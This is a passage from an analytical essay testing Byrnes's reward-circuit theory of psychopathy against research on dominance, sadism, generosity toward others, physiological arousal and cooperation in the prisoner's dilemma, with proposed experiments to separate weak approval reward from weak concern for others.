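The correlation of .38 is less informative than it looks, because a scale for domineering, self-centred traits ought to correlate with a wish for authority. The correlations with lack of empathy are more useful. Adolescents with little empathy wanted prestige less than others did, as Byrnes would predict, but wanted authority about as much. On average, someone two standard deviations above the mean in lack of empathy would be at about the 27th percentile for the prestige motive and the 48th for the dominance motive. In this sample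 at least, the wish for dominance seems to be neither weaker nor stronger in adolescents with little empathy.

This is some of the best evidence for Byrnes so far, but it has several weaknesses. Both correlations were weaker among the university students than among the adolescents, at −.14 for prestige and lack of empathy and .17 for dominance and egocentrism. These differences are larger than chance would usually produce, though the students came from one private university and filled in a different version of the personality scale. The study also didn't measure psychopathy. The questionnaire may not separate the two motives well, since a model with dominance and prestige as distinct factors fitted the answers poorly in both age groups. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the adolescents. Its tables of predictions list .22 and −.18 instead of .38 and −.30, but the confidence intervals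 in the text match the larger figures.

Few adult studies have measured both these motives and psychopathy. Tackett and colleagues describe one by Blötner and colleagues (2021), in which people who rated themselves high in dominance reported more psychopathy and sadism than people high in prestige. Both motives were associated with narcissism and Machiavellianism. These findings fit Byrnes's division, but they don't show that people with psychopathic traits want prestige less than the average person does.

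The link with dominance also depends on the psychopathy scale. Some scales include fearless dominance, a trait similar to boldness, so they will correlate with dominance partly by definition. *Whither dominance?*, a review of dominance in humans and other primates, suggests that this trait may lie outside clinical psychopathy altogether. The review also puts the correlation between narcissism and general dominance at about .5, so narcissism could account for some of the apparent taste for power, just as it could account for enjoyment of admiration.

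*Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites a meta-analysis in which people with psychopathic traits had held more leadership positions, but their peers did not rate them higher as informal leaders. This could be because they were good at taking charge but no better than others at winning willing followers. The evidence is indirect because it doesn't show which of the two they wanted.

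### Leedom's motivational theory

In *Psychopathy*, the psychiatrist Leedom (2016) puts dominance at the centre of the condition. Most theories of psychopathy describe a deficit, such as a lack of empathy or self-control, but Leedom objects that a deficit does not explain why a person would want to lie, bully and cheat. Autistic people can also have trouble with empathy, but they are not typically manipulative.

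Leedom's alternative begins with four innate systems, for attachment, caregiving, dominance and sex, each of which makes certain social experiences rewarding. The caregiving system makes it rewarding to look after someone, and the dominance system makes it rewarding when others submit. Attachment begins to develop in a child's first year and caregiving soon afterwards, while dominance normally develops after the second year. By then, love for others can restrain the child's wish to dominate them. If genes or early experience keep the capacity for love from developing, nothing restrains that wish.

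Leedom usually describes the resulting need for power as excessive, but also writes that people without caring motives are left with neediness, dominance and sex when they are around others. On that account, their enjoyment of dominance could be ordinary, with fewer other motives competing with it. Byrnes could accept this version easily, since he also thinks psychopathy removes some social rewards and leaves others.

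There is little direct evidence for an excessive need for power. Leedom cites only one study of power motivation itself, which found higher levels in delinquent girls, but delinquency is not the same as psychopathy. In another study, offenders completed unfinished sentences, and those with higher scores on Hare's psychopathy checklist wrote more about having power and dominating people. Offenders whose answers lacked these themes were almost never psychopathic, but many whose answers included them were not psychopathic either.

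Much of the remaining evidence is circular. Leedom treats superficial charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation as a style of dominance, but these four items make up the interpersonal facet of the checklist, so psychopathy must be associated with dominance regardless of what people enjoy. Leedom also counts generosity as a possible dominance strategy, which makes it difficult to say what behaviour would contradict the theory. Leedom's claim that people with psychopathy find it highly aversive to be controlled is easier to test, and the adult Passivity scores don't support it.

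The theory offers a new explanation for the ordinary Admiration scores. Leedom thinks people with psychopathy seek attention and flattering feedback to confirm their superior status. One of Leedom's cases is Christian Karl Gerhartsreiter, a con artist and convicted murderer who called himself Clark Rockefeller and was married to a financial executive for 12 years. The false name could have brought him respect, money and a secret advantage over everyone he fooled, and it is unclear from his story which of these he enjoyed.

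If Leedom is right, Byrnes could say that people with psychopathic traits enjoy admiration through the dominance drive and still lack approval reward. Researchers could test this by varying what a compliment implies about rank. For example, a boss who tells a new employee that she is coming along nicely shows approval but also reminds her that the boss is the one judging her. Someone who wants approval should enjoy the remark, while someone who wants only rank should find it irritating and prefer praise from a person who defers to them.

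### Pleasure in pain and pleasure in power

Some definitions of sadism combine the enjoyment of suffering with the enjoyment of control. *Everyday Sadism as a Predictor of Rape Myth Acceptance* describes everyday sadism as hurting people for pleasure in order to humiliate, punish or control them. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* defines sadism as pleasure in others' physical or emotional suffering, and distinguishes direct sadism, in which the person causes the suffering, from vicarious sadism, in which they only watch. A spectator has no power over the victim, so studying vicarious sadism could help separate the two kinds of enjoyment. The paper also cites student samples in which about 7% reported sadism below the level of a disorder.

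*Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* reports that both psychopathy and everyday sadism also correlate with schadenfreude, which it defines as pleasure in a misfortune that one did not directly cause. It also describes a laboratory experiment in which everyday sadists accepted a disadvantage for the chance to put a live bug in a grinder. A bug can't admire anyone, and it hardly submits as a frightened rat or employee does. Power over it might still be enjoyable, but a drive that responds to other people's fear doesn't explain the sadists' choice well.

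Sadism questionnaires may also exaggerate how much pleasure people take in harming others. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* had people read short descriptions of harm and say how they felt and whether they would do something similar. For emotional harm, everyday sadism correlated at .37 with willingness to inflict it but only .13 with positive feelings about it. The link with positive feelings disappeared once the researchers controlled for affective sadism, a narrower trait. Negative Social Potency may have the same problem, since some people who agree that they enjoy embarrassing others may mean mainly that they do it and don't feel bad.

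### The tension over schadenfreude

Byrnes's theory predicts that people with psychopathy should get little pleasure from anyone's suffering. In the toy formula, reward is arousal times friendliness times the other person's apparent feeling. Suppose Tom learns that a rival has lost a promotion, and that the rival's friendliness setting is −0.5 and his apparent feeling is −0.6. If Tom's arousal is 0.8, the reward is 0.8 × (−0.5) × (−0.6) = 0.24, the same as he got from Zoe's smile. If his arousal were a tenth as high, the reward would be only 0.024.

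Byrnes accepts this consequence, at least in general terms, in a footnote to *Social drives 2*. Yet enjoyment of cruelty rises more steeply with psychopathic traits than any other pleasure does.

Part of the rise could come from losing an aversion. Most people find it unpleasant to hurt someone they don't regard as an enemy, but a person with a weak circuit would not. People two standard deviations above the mean in psychopathic traits are still expected to score slightly below neutral on enjoyment of cruelty. Byrnes would predict this shift from dislike to near indifference.

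Indifference doesn't account for everyone, however. If scores spread around the expected value in a bell curve, about three in ten people at that level would score above neutral, as would about two thirds of people three standard deviations above the mean. The real shares may differ because cruelty scores don't follow a bell curve, but some people with strong psychopathic traits apparently do enjoy cruelty.

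Byrnes could attribute psychopaths' enjoyment of cruelty to the separate drive to feel feared. In his 2024 sketch this drive also depends on arousal, so he would first have to change that. Even then, the drive would explain only some of the cruelty. It could explain why a bully enjoys a victim's fear, but not why a swindler enjoys deceiving someone who trusts him. Leedom quotes a clinician's description of the manipulator's "exhilaration at having put something over on the other person", and that pleasure depends on the victim not knowing. The drive also wouldn't explain why someone enjoys a stranger's accident, since the stranger isn't submitting to them. A broader drive for control, like Leedom's, would explain the swindler's pleasure but not the enjoyment of an accident.

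Byrnes could also attribute the cruelty to a different group of people. He divides people with antisocial personality disorder into those with an anger disorder and those with low arousal. Angry people would often see others as enemies and react to them strongly, so they should enjoy an enemy's suffering a great deal. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes ruled out low-arousal psychopathy for a reader who was sensitive to others' opinions. That reader also described bursts of anger and a strong rush of pleasure from cruelty, which fits this explanation but is only one anecdote.

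Research suggests that this is not the main explanation. If it were, enjoyment of cruelty should go mostly with the impulsive, hot-tempered side of psychopathy. But Quinapanta-Castro and colleagues conclude from their review that the affective and interpersonal facets are the best predictors of sadism. In the Social Reward Questionnaire studies, the Interpersonal facet also had the strongest correlation with Negative Social Potency in all three adult samples. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* links both traits to a weak startle reflex, so weak reactions and a taste for cruelty can go together. However, startle is a reaction to sudden threat, not the rise in arousal that Byrnes thinks accompanies eye contact.

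People with psychopathic traits might have only moderately low arousal but see almost everyone as an enemy, which could fit the evidence better than low arousal alone. With the circuit's arousal at 0.4 and friendliness at −1, a person whose apparent feeling was −0.6 would produce a reward of 0.24, as much as Tom got from his rival's misfortune. Cruelty would then be enjoyable and kindness unpleasant. But because an enemy's pleasure is unpleasant, admiration from most people should become unpleasant too, and the adult samples show no decline in the enjoyment of admiration.

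People who score high on Negative Social Potency may simply enjoy winning and getting their way, with the victim's pain incidental. If so, Byrnes has little to explain. This would account for some of the .70 correlation, especially as the interpersonal facet is about manipulation, but not for the correlation with schadenfreude, because spectators have no control over what happens to the victim.

The explanation most promising for Byrnes is that callous people learn to enjoy cruelty. Quinapanta-Castro and colleagues cite a model by the psychologist James Blair in which a weak response to other people's fear makes aggression easier and lets a person learn to take pleasure in harm. Most boys who took a younger child's money would feel bad when the child cried, and this would spoil the reward. A boy who felt nothing would fully enjoy the money, the excitement and his friends' laughter. By Byrnes's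 own account of learning, the sight of a crying child could come to seem good in itself to him. Later he might enjoy seeing strangers cry, even when he gained nothing.

With this explanation, Byrnes would be using learned pleasure to explain why enjoyment of cruelty rises, and he may also need it to explain why enjoyment of admiration doesn't fall. If he can appeal to learning whenever a pleasure is stronger than predicted, his theory is hard to test with questionnaires about adults. Learned pleasure should at least depend on people's histories. Callous children who never gained anything by hurting others should not grow up to enjoy it, and the enjoyment should fade in adults who no longer gain anything from cruelty.

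An experiment could also separate the remaining explanations. Participants would see someone they disliked suffer an accident, suffer because of something the participant did, or submit to the participant without suffering. Researchers would record how much participants enjoyed each outcome and how much their pupils widened at that moment. If low-arousal people with psychopathy enjoyed only the submission, Byrnes's separate drive would be much more plausible. If they enjoyed the accident just as much, he would need either the learning explanation or a circuit in which low arousal doesn't weaken spite.

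## Weak approval reward or weak concern for others

Byrnes thinks that people with psychopathy lack both approval reward and sympathy reward, but a lack of sympathy reward alone might explain psychopathy. Callous adults enjoy kindness less than other people do, but in most samples they enjoy admiration about as much as others do. Someone who likes applause and doesn't mind who gets hurt would answer the questionnaires this way. If most people with psychopathy are like that, then they have approval reward too, though it may still be innate.

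### Four combinations of the two rewards

If each reward is either present or absent, there are four kinds of person. In the table, the person watching is someone the giver admires but who has no power over the giver.

| Rewards the person has | Secret giving | Watched giving | Guilt | Embarrassment | Enjoyment of praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and approval | Some | More than in secret | About harm and about blame | Normal | Normal |
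| Sympathy only | Some | Same as in secret | About harm, even if nobody would blame them | Faint | Mostly for what praise brings |
| Approval only | A little, out of pride | Much more than in secret | About blame, even if nobody got hurt | Normal | Normal |
| Neither | None | None | Faint or absent | Faint | Only for what praise brings |

Byrnes's hypothesis puts people with psychopathy in the "neither" row, and the simpler explanation puts them in the "approval only" row. Both predict that people with psychopathy will give little in secret and feel little guilt about harm, but their predictions differ on giving while watched, embarrassment and praise.

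A person with approval reward alone still gives a little in secret because, in Byrnes's account, imagined approval is rewarding too. *Social drives 2* compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Someone who knows the spider can't get out is still anxious at first, just as someone who knows a gift will stay secret still feels at first that somebody might find out. A secret gift therefore doesn't prove that the giver cares about the recipient.

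An experimenter could still tell the two rewards apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the recipient's relief is worth 0.10 to anyone with sympathy reward. Suppose also that an admired observer's approval is worth 0.24 to anyone with approval reward, and that imagined approval is worth a fifth of that, or about 0.05.

| Rewards the person has | Value of giving in secret | Value of giving when watched | Difference |
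|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and approval | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Sympathy only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Approval only | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between watched and secret giving depends only on approval reward. Either kind alone is ambiguous. If giving cost 0.08, for example, people with both rewards and people with sympathy alone would give whether or not anyone watched, so the experimenter could not tell them apart.

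The adult questionnaire results fit "approval only" better than "neither", as does White's finding that students high in primary psychopathy were more likely than others to say they help best when watched. Guilt is harder to explain with "approval only". Someone who cares what others think should feel bad when they imagine being blamed, yet clinicians since Cleckley have described people with psychopathy as having little remorse. These descriptions would support Byrnes if the clinicians meant every kind of remorse. But an offender who told an interviewer "I was so humiliated when it came out" would probably still score high for lack of remorse, because the humiliation is about himself and not the victim.

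Measures of guilt in children have the same problem. Colasante and colleagues (2020) recorded skin conductance and breathing-related changes in heart rate in 150 eight-year-olds while they imagined breaking rules. Children whose bodies became calmer reported less guilt, and those who reported less guilt tended to be more aggressive, according to their caregivers. Byrnes would expect this if low arousal weakens guilt, but the children could have felt guilty because they pictured either a victim or an angry adult.

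### Giving up money for other people

There is good evidence that people with strong psychopathic traits care less about what happens to others. Nero and colleagues asked their 288 very high scorers and 427 controls to imagine a list of 100 people, from the person closest to them (number 1) to a stranger (number 100). Participants named real people for seven places on the list. For each person named, they made nine choices between keeping a sum for themselves, which ranged from $155 down to $75, and splitting $150 equally with that person. A participant who would rather split the money than keep $155 was willing to give up $80 so that the other person could have $75.

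People usually give up less as social distance grows, and the decline roughly follows the curve

*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*),

where *v* is the amount they give up, *N* is the other person's place on the list, *V*₀ is the value at distance zero, and *k* is how steeply generosity falls. The high scorers had much steeper curves. After controls for age, gender, income and reasoning ability, the average logarithm of *k* was 1.56 higher in their group. If these are natural logarithms, *k* was about 4.8 times as large.

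Suppose, for example, that *V*₀ is $80 and a typical control has a *k* of .05. A high scorer would then have a *k* of about .24.

| Place on the list | Control gives up | High scorer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest person) | $76 | $65 |
| 10 | $53 | $24 |
| 100 (stranger) | $13 | $3 |

When Nero and colleagues put the three triarchic traits into one model, only meanness predicted steeper curves, so neither boldness (fearless self-confidence) nor disinhibition (poor impulse control) seems to be the reason for them. The money was hypothetical, and most of the high scorers had sought out information about psychopathy, which may make them unusual. But the gap between the groups was large, at about 0.9 standard deviations, and it held up in several reanalyses.

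Nero and colleagues interpret the choices as a measure of how much people value others' welfare. The choices could also depend on approval, since a participant who imagines giving $75 to a close friend may well imagine the friend's thanks. Imagined thanks would matter less for the stranger at the end of the list, but a participant might still enjoy looking generous to the researchers or to themselves. The task shows that something is missing in the high scorers, but not whether it is enjoyment of approval, concern for others, or both.

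The shape of the curve could in principle test Byrnes's explanation. If low arousal weakened every reward by the same factor, high scorers would be less generous by the same proportion at every distance, including towards the person closest to them. If people who matter little fail to trigger the circuit at all, as in Byrnes's example of Phoebe, generosity should fall off faster with distance. The higher *k* seems to favour the second possibility. But if Nero and colleagues used the same *V*₀ for everyone, as their description suggests, a curve that was lower at every distance would also produce a higher *k*. Their data are public, so other researchers could refit the curves and let *V*₀ vary.

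Weak concern for others may be only part of the reason why the study's high scorers behave badly. They reported far more antisocial behaviour than the controls, but their steeper curves statistically accounted for only about 4% of that difference. The true share is probably higher, because a single task with imaginary money is a crude measure of concern.

Less generous people behaved worse than more generous people among the high scorers, but not among the controls. Something other than concern for others apparently keeps ordinary selfish people from behaving badly, and it works less well in people with strong psychopathic traits. Byrnes could say that this is approval reward, but fear of punishment and self-control are equally good candidates. The pattern also disappeared when the researchers used psychopathy scores as a continuous measure instead of comparing two groups.

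### Working for somebody else

Actual effort is a better test than imaginary money. In *Reduced prosocial motivation and effort in adolescents with conduct problems*, Gaule, Martin and colleagues (2024) tested 94 boys aged 11 to 16. Of these, 61 had conduct problems, 27 with high callous-unemotional traits and 34 with lower ones, and the other 33 were developing typically. In each round, a boy could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handgrip at 30 to 70% of his full strength and earn two to six. The credits counted towards gift vouchers. In half of the rounds he earned them for himself, and in the other half for "John", a boy at another school. John was fictional, but the boys believed he would get a voucher.

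All three groups chose to work in about 80% of the rounds that benefited themselves. In the rounds that benefited John, the typical boys worked 52% of the time, the less callous boys with conduct problems 44%, and the callous boys 41%. General laziness therefore doesn't explain why the boys with conduct problems worked less for John. Callousness also had little to do with it, since the two groups with conduct problems hardly differed.

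Gaule and colleagues also estimated how quickly effort reduced the value of the credits. In the model that fitted best, this value is

credits − *k* × effort².

On average, *k* was about three times as high for John's credits as for a boy's own. Suppose a boy has a *k* of 0.1 for himself and 0.3 for John, and effort runs from 1 to 4. At the highest effort, six credits are worth 6 − 0.1 × 16 = 4.4 if they are his own and 6 − 0.3 × 16 = 1.2 if they are John's, barely more than the one credit for resting. In boys with conduct problems and callous traits, this ratio was about twice as high as in typical boys. If the boy's *k* for himself stays at 0.1, doubling the ratio raises his *k* for John to 0.6. The same offer is then worth −3.6, and even at effort level 3, six credits for John are worth less than resting.

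Once they had agreed to work for John, the callous boys squeezed less hard for him, relative to their effort for themselves, than either of the other groups did. They didn't fail more often as a result, because they squeezed just hard enough to succeed, while the other boys squeezed harder than they needed to.

This may be relevant to approval reward. Squeezing harder than necessary earned John nothing more, so concern for his voucher doesn't obviously explain it. Gaule and colleagues cite research finding that people judge helpers more by their sacrifice than by the result. Extra effort is therefore a good way to win approval, and an ordinary boy may enjoy feeling like someone who tries hard for others. If the callous boys got less of that feeling, they would have less reason to do more than the minimum.

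But a boy who cared about John might also squeeze harder to be sure of reaching the target. Gaule and colleagues did not test whether the boys cared about looking generous, and they warn that their small sample made false positives more likely. In a simple follow-up, researchers could tell the boys exactly when they had reached the target and then record who kept squeezing, with and without an admired older boy in the room.

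### Affiliative reward

Kindness could also lose its appeal because the person gets little pleasure from being close to others, a third possible reason. Psychologists call this pleasure affiliative reward. It differs from sympathy reward because a person can enjoy an evening with a friend who is neither happy nor sad, and from approval reward because the friend doesn't have to be impressed. Byrnes also attributes love, loneliness and the urge to spend time with people to circuits other than the one behind sympathy and approval.

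According to the STAR (sensitivity to threat and affiliative reward) model, children become callous when they inherit both a weak response to threat and a weak tendency to form bonds. Roman, Dobrean and Florean (2023), in *Explaining the “parenting – callous-unemotional traits – antisocial behavior” axis in early adolescence*, tested the part about bonds in 1,132 Romanian schoolchildren with an average age of 12. The children rated the companionship, intimacy and affection in their relationships with their mother, father and best friend, and how valued they felt in each.

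Children who reported less of these rewards with their parents were more callous and uncaring, and they in turn reported more aggression and rule-breaking. Rewards from a best friend had no link with callousness and only a weak one with being uncaring. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which callous children are generally insensitive to people, whether to their affection, welfare or approval, because such children should get less out of friendships too. It is especially hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view, which predicts that young teenagers care much more about their peers' opinions than about those of most adults.

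Upbringing explains the pattern more simply. How involved parents were, how well they kept track of their children and how often they hit them accounted for 55% of the differences in reward from parents, but only 2% for reward from friends. Some questionnaire items also measured how often a child spends fun time with the person, so a child with cold parents would score low however much the child enjoyed affection when it was given.

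Byrnes generally prefers to explain personality differences by innate drives because of research on heritability. Roman and colleagues cite estimates that genes account for 36 to 67% of the variation in callous-unemotional traits, which is consistent with both explanations. Their own data come from a single survey, so callous children may also have driven their parents away.

### Whether arousal is low

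Byrnes's account depends on low arousal to explain why sympathy and approval would both be weak while hunger and other drives stay normal. *Born this way*, a review of the causes of psychopathy, describes two older meta-analyses that partly support him. Lorber combined 95 studies and found that psychopathy was associated with lower skin conductance, both at rest and during tasks, but had no clear effect for heart rate. Portnoy and Farrington combined 114 studies and found a lower resting heart rate in antisocial people, but their results differed considerably depending on whether a study measured psychopathy, aggression, violence or offending.

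A more recent meta-analysis, *Heart rate and skin conductance associations with physical aggression, psychopathy* (2022), covers 769 results from 101 studies published by January 2020. The effects were largest for psychopathy and for the most violent offenders, which gives Byrnes some support. But the effects varied widely, went in both directions, and depended on the task, the bodily measure and the method of analysis. If low arousal were the root cause of psychopathy, samples with normal or high arousal should be harder to find.

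Individual studies are just as inconsistent. *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression* reports no link in young adults with several social and psychological problems. PsyPost's *New research identifies cardiac markers of callous-unemotional traits in juvenile offenders* describes a study in which more callous juveniles had a *higher* resting heart rate, while adult offenders showed no link. Habits that affect the heart, such as smoking, may explain some of the inconsistency. In *Heart Rate and Psychopathic Traits*, resting heart rate at 18 was unrelated to a personality-based psychopathy score until the researchers adjusted for smoking. After the adjustment, people with higher scores had lower heart rates.

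None of this directly tests Byrnes's claim, which is about the brief jump in arousal during social contact. The closest studies put people under social stress. In *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy*, Eisenbarth, Patrick and colleagues (2026) conclude that a low resting heart rate is an important sign of psychopathy but call the results for social stress mixed.

One study that Eisenbarth and colleagues review comes close to testing embarrassment. Researchers asked 138 men from temporary employment agencies to give a two-minute speech about their own worst faults. In men with strong psychopathic traits, especially those who were manipulative and callous, the bodily reactions they reported did not match those the instruments recorded. The review cites this study and another as evidence that people with psychopathy can report stress while their bodies react weakly. Byrnes predicts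 a weak bodily reaction to an embarrassing speech. He would also expect these men to feel less embarrassed, and that prediction fails if they reported their feelings accurately.

Low reactivity to stress doesn't seem necessary for psychopathy. In another study that recruited from employment agencies, heart rates under stress rose *more* than average in men with psychopathy who had never been convicted of a crime, and less in those who had. The unconvicted men still scored high on Hare's interview. Low reactivity may instead make people with psychopathy more likely to get caught, in which case researchers who recruit in prisons would overestimate how common low arousal is among people with psychopathy.

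### Fear and attention

David Lykken attributed the same findings to a lack of fear. He argued that a child who isn't frightened of punishment never learns to feel bad about the behavior that leads to it. Both embarrassment and guilt would be faint, as in the "neither" row of the table, but enjoyment of praise would be normal. That combination fits the adult questionnaire results better than Byrnes's hypothesis does. Lykken's account has more trouble explaining why someone gives less to a friend when there is nothing to fear either way.

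Some researchers now think that people with psychopathic traits enjoy fear rather than lack it. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros, 2025) reports an experiment in which 211 volunteers saw frightening and pleasant pictures and responded as if moving towards or away from them. People with more of the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy moved towards frightening pictures somewhat faster (*r* = −.20 with response time) and rated them more positively (*r* = .37).

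The word "enjoyment" overstates the result in ordinary volunteers. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the frightening pictures got an average rating of 1.78 (SD = 0.55). Someone two standard deviations above the mean in these traits would be expected to rate them about 1.78 + 2 × .37 × 0.55 ≈ 2.2, which is still very negative. If disapproval works in the same way, people with psychopathic traits may find a scolding a little less unpleasant than others do but still dislike it.

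Inattention is another possible explanation. Schneider and colleagues describe theories in which people with psychopathy react weakly to threats because they don't process them properly. A man concentrating on winning an argument, for example, may not notice that his friend looks hurt. Byrnes allows for this by listing inattention to the other person as one reason disapproval may not hurt. Someone whose approval reward works normally but who rarely notices other people's reactions would behave much like someone without approval reward.

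The best-known evidence for this view is a brain-imaging study by Meffert and colleagues (2013). They showed 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men short films of hands touching each other in loving, painful or rejecting ways. As they watched, the offenders had less activity than the other men in brain regions that respond when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference shrank considerably. Gaule and colleagues describe a similar pattern in callous adolescents, who seem able to take another person's perspective but less motivated to do so.

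If empathy appears on request, the mechanism for it can't be entirely missing. This counts against the simplest version of Byrnes's claim, in which the whole circuit is always weak, but he could reply that brain activity in these regions isn't a reward. The offenders may have worked out what the hands would feel without caring. To test this, researchers would need to check whether the instruction also makes people more willing to help. They could test approval the same way, by asking participants to picture how an admired person sees them and then measuring pride or embarrassment.

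### One condition or several

These explanations could each apply to different people if psychopathy is more than one condition. In the 1940s the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman distinguished primary psychopathy, an inherited emotional defect in fearless and predatory people, from secondary psychopathy, in which antisocial behaviour comes with anxiety and other emotional problems. Byrnes similarly separates low arousal from an anger disorder. His low-arousal group resembles Karpman's primary type, but his angry group covers only some people of the secondary type, because anger and anxiety differ.

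A mixture of types would help explain the confusing results on arousal. Suppose that half of the people with high psychopathy scores have arousal half a standard deviation below normal, and the other half are the same distance above it. Their average would be normal, but their spread would be wider, at √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 standard deviations. This is close to the unusually wide variation that *Psychopathy and arousal* described in 1977. Samples would then show low or high arousal depending on which type was more common in them.

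Weak concern for others may itself have opposite causes. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests that some people shut others out because sympathy hurts too much. He compares them to a park visitor who might pick up one piece of litter but, faced with a dumpster's worth, will go to another part of the park. Someone who finds a friend's distress unbearable may likewise walk away or get angry, and look as callous as someone who feels nothing. Researchers can't tell these two people apart using questionnaires about enjoyment of kindness.

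Researchers also disagree about which features of psychopathy matter most. Noba, a publisher of free psychology textbooks, notes that Cleckley's cases included doctors and professors who did mostly nonphysical harm through impulsive selfishness. In the 1960s, William and Joan McCord instead considered "guiltlessness" and "lovelessness" central. A person who can't form attachments fits the research on affiliative reward better than it fits Byrnes's hypothesis. But one of Cleckley's charming professors might still enjoy an audience's approval.

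Some critics go further and doubt that psychopathy is a useful diagnosis at all. The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen argues that decades of research have failed to confirm the special deficits that the diagnosis assumes. A systematic review he co-authored, *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), found mostly no relationship between psychopathy and this region at the front of the brain. If the critics are right, there may be no single missing drive. People could get the same score for callousness for different reasons, such as their upbringing, a fearless temperament, anger or selfishness.

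Eisenbarth and colleagues disagree, and think psychopathy is a neurodevelopmental disorder. They cite its early signs, its partly genetic basis, its stability over life and differences in brain structure and function. For example, people with high psychopathy scores at age 28 had shown less fear and more disinhibition at age three. These findings make it unlikely that the label is arbitrary, but they don't show that everyone given that label has the same problem. Many different genes and experiences can produce a stable trait, as they do with height.

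The label is also useful for prediction, even if we don't know what causes the traits it describes. In the study by Nero and colleagues, 86% of the high scorers said they had committed at least one crime, compared with 42% of the controls, even though the questionnaire that defined the groups gives crime little weight.

### An observer who can do nothing for you

Researchers could separate weak approval reward from weak concern by extending the donation experiment proposed earlier, in which an admired observer can do nothing for the participant. Participants would first watch a set of short films and choose the person in them they would most like to impress, perhaps a musician, an athlete or a surgeon. This observer would watch and hear them by video and react with smiles and a few warm words, but would never learn their name, meet them again or have any say over their pay.

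Participants would then decide how much of £20 of their own earnings to give to a stranger in hospital. They would do this once in secret, once in front of the admired observer, and once in front of someone who would later decide whether they got a bonus. In the secret condition, even the researchers would be unable to link a gift to its giver. The bonus condition would show whether participants noticed the audience and could adapt to it. Using real money and letting participants choose the amount would avoid the problem of two kinds of person both giving because it costs little.

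A second task should benefit nobody. Participants could hold a handgrip for as long as possible, either alone or with the observer watching. Concern for others gives no reason to hold on longer, so any extra time in front of the observer would have to come from wanting to impress the observer. The observer's praise should sound like a judge's rather than a fan's, so that people who want only rank would not enjoy it.

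Two further changes would test the explanations based on fear and attention. First, the observer would either smile or show no reaction, but never frown, to minimize the role of fear of criticism. Second, researchers would tell half of the participants to watch the observer's face and think about what that person was feeling. Researchers could also record pupil size when the observer looked up, which would finally measure the brief rise in arousal that Byrnes's circuit depends on.

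Participants who learned to like approval only because it is usually useful might still respond to a powerless observer out of habit. Byrnes's spider example suggests that just telling them the observer has no power wouldn't stop this response. The experiment should therefore run over many sessions with the same kind of powerless observer, so that a learned pleasure has time to fade.

The researchers would recruit people with high interview scores on the affective facet, measure their narcissism, and check that ordinary participants give more in front of the observer. The study would need about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups in how much the observer affected them.

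If callous participants gave little in secret but responded to the powerless observer as strongly as everyone else, they would lack concern for others but not approval reward. If they responded only to the person with the bonus, Byrnes would have the evidence he hasn't been able to get from questionnaires. If they responded to the powerless observer only after being told to watch that person's face, their approval reward would be intact but seldom triggered, and a therapist could try to train their attention. Callous participants could also differ from one another, with some performing eagerly for the surgeon on the screen and others letting go of the handgrip as soon as it became uncomfortable.

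## Cooperation, norms and planning in people with psychopathic traits

Approval gives people an everyday reason to keep promises, obey rules and stick to plans, because friends tend to admire those who do. Someone who got little pleasure from approval would have to rely on other reasons, and might behave differently. Studying people with high psychopathy scores is an imperfect test of this, since many report enjoying admiration about as much as anyone else. If they behave unusually, the cause may be callousness, impulsivity or anger rather than weak approval reward.

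### Cooperating when it pays

Researchers often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, used these payoffs, in points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2.5 each | You 0, partner 5 |
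| You defect | You 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 points instead of 2.5 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 2.5. Over many rounds, a player can respond to a defection by defecting in turn, so even someone who cares nothing for the partner or the partner's opinion may earn more points by cooperating.

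Balbuena and colleagues review several earlier studies that found less cooperation among people with psychopathic traits. In one, 24 male inpatients with psychopathy defected more often than 24 men from the general population. In another, prisoners with higher psychopathy scores cooperated less and were more willing to take bribes.

The inpatients may have had good reason to defect. They played against a computer that retaliated only after two defections in a row, so a calculating player would defect in every other round. With the payoffs above, that would earn 3.75 points a round without provoking retaliation, compared with 2.5 for steady cooperation.

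Other studies in the review suggest that people with psychopathic traits adjust to their opponents. Fearless dominance, the bold side of psychopathy, helped players against forgiving opponents and hurt them against harsh ones. People with psychopathic traits can also cooperate when they expect a partner to be useful later, though this may take them more effort than it takes others.

For their experiment, Balbuena and colleagues recruited 60 male Canadian students, 31 from the top quarter on a psychopathy questionnaire and 29 from the bottom quarter. The students sat back to back in pairs and played 40 rounds against each other. The high scorers averaged about 2.5 per item on a scale from 1 to 4, halfway between disagreeing and agreeing, so few would have been close to clinical psychopathy.

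The high scorers did not clearly defect more than the low scorers. Their odds of defecting were an estimated 1.35 times as high, but the margin of error is wide. If low scorers defected in half of the rounds, the true rate for high scorers could be anywhere from about 43% to 71%.

The two groups also won almost the same number of points, 73 and 74 on average. Two players who always cooperated would have won 100 each, so even the low scorers fell well short of full cooperation. Each point was worth one cent, on top of a flat payment of $5, so careless play cost participants little.

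### Retaliation as a deterrent

The groups differed most clearly in how they responded to a partner's defection. High scorers defected in return 78% of the time and low scorers 68%. Otherwise, they defected 42% and 45% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. The 10-point gap in retaliation is less certain than its reported significance suggests, because the test treated every round as independent even though each player's choices tended to be similar.

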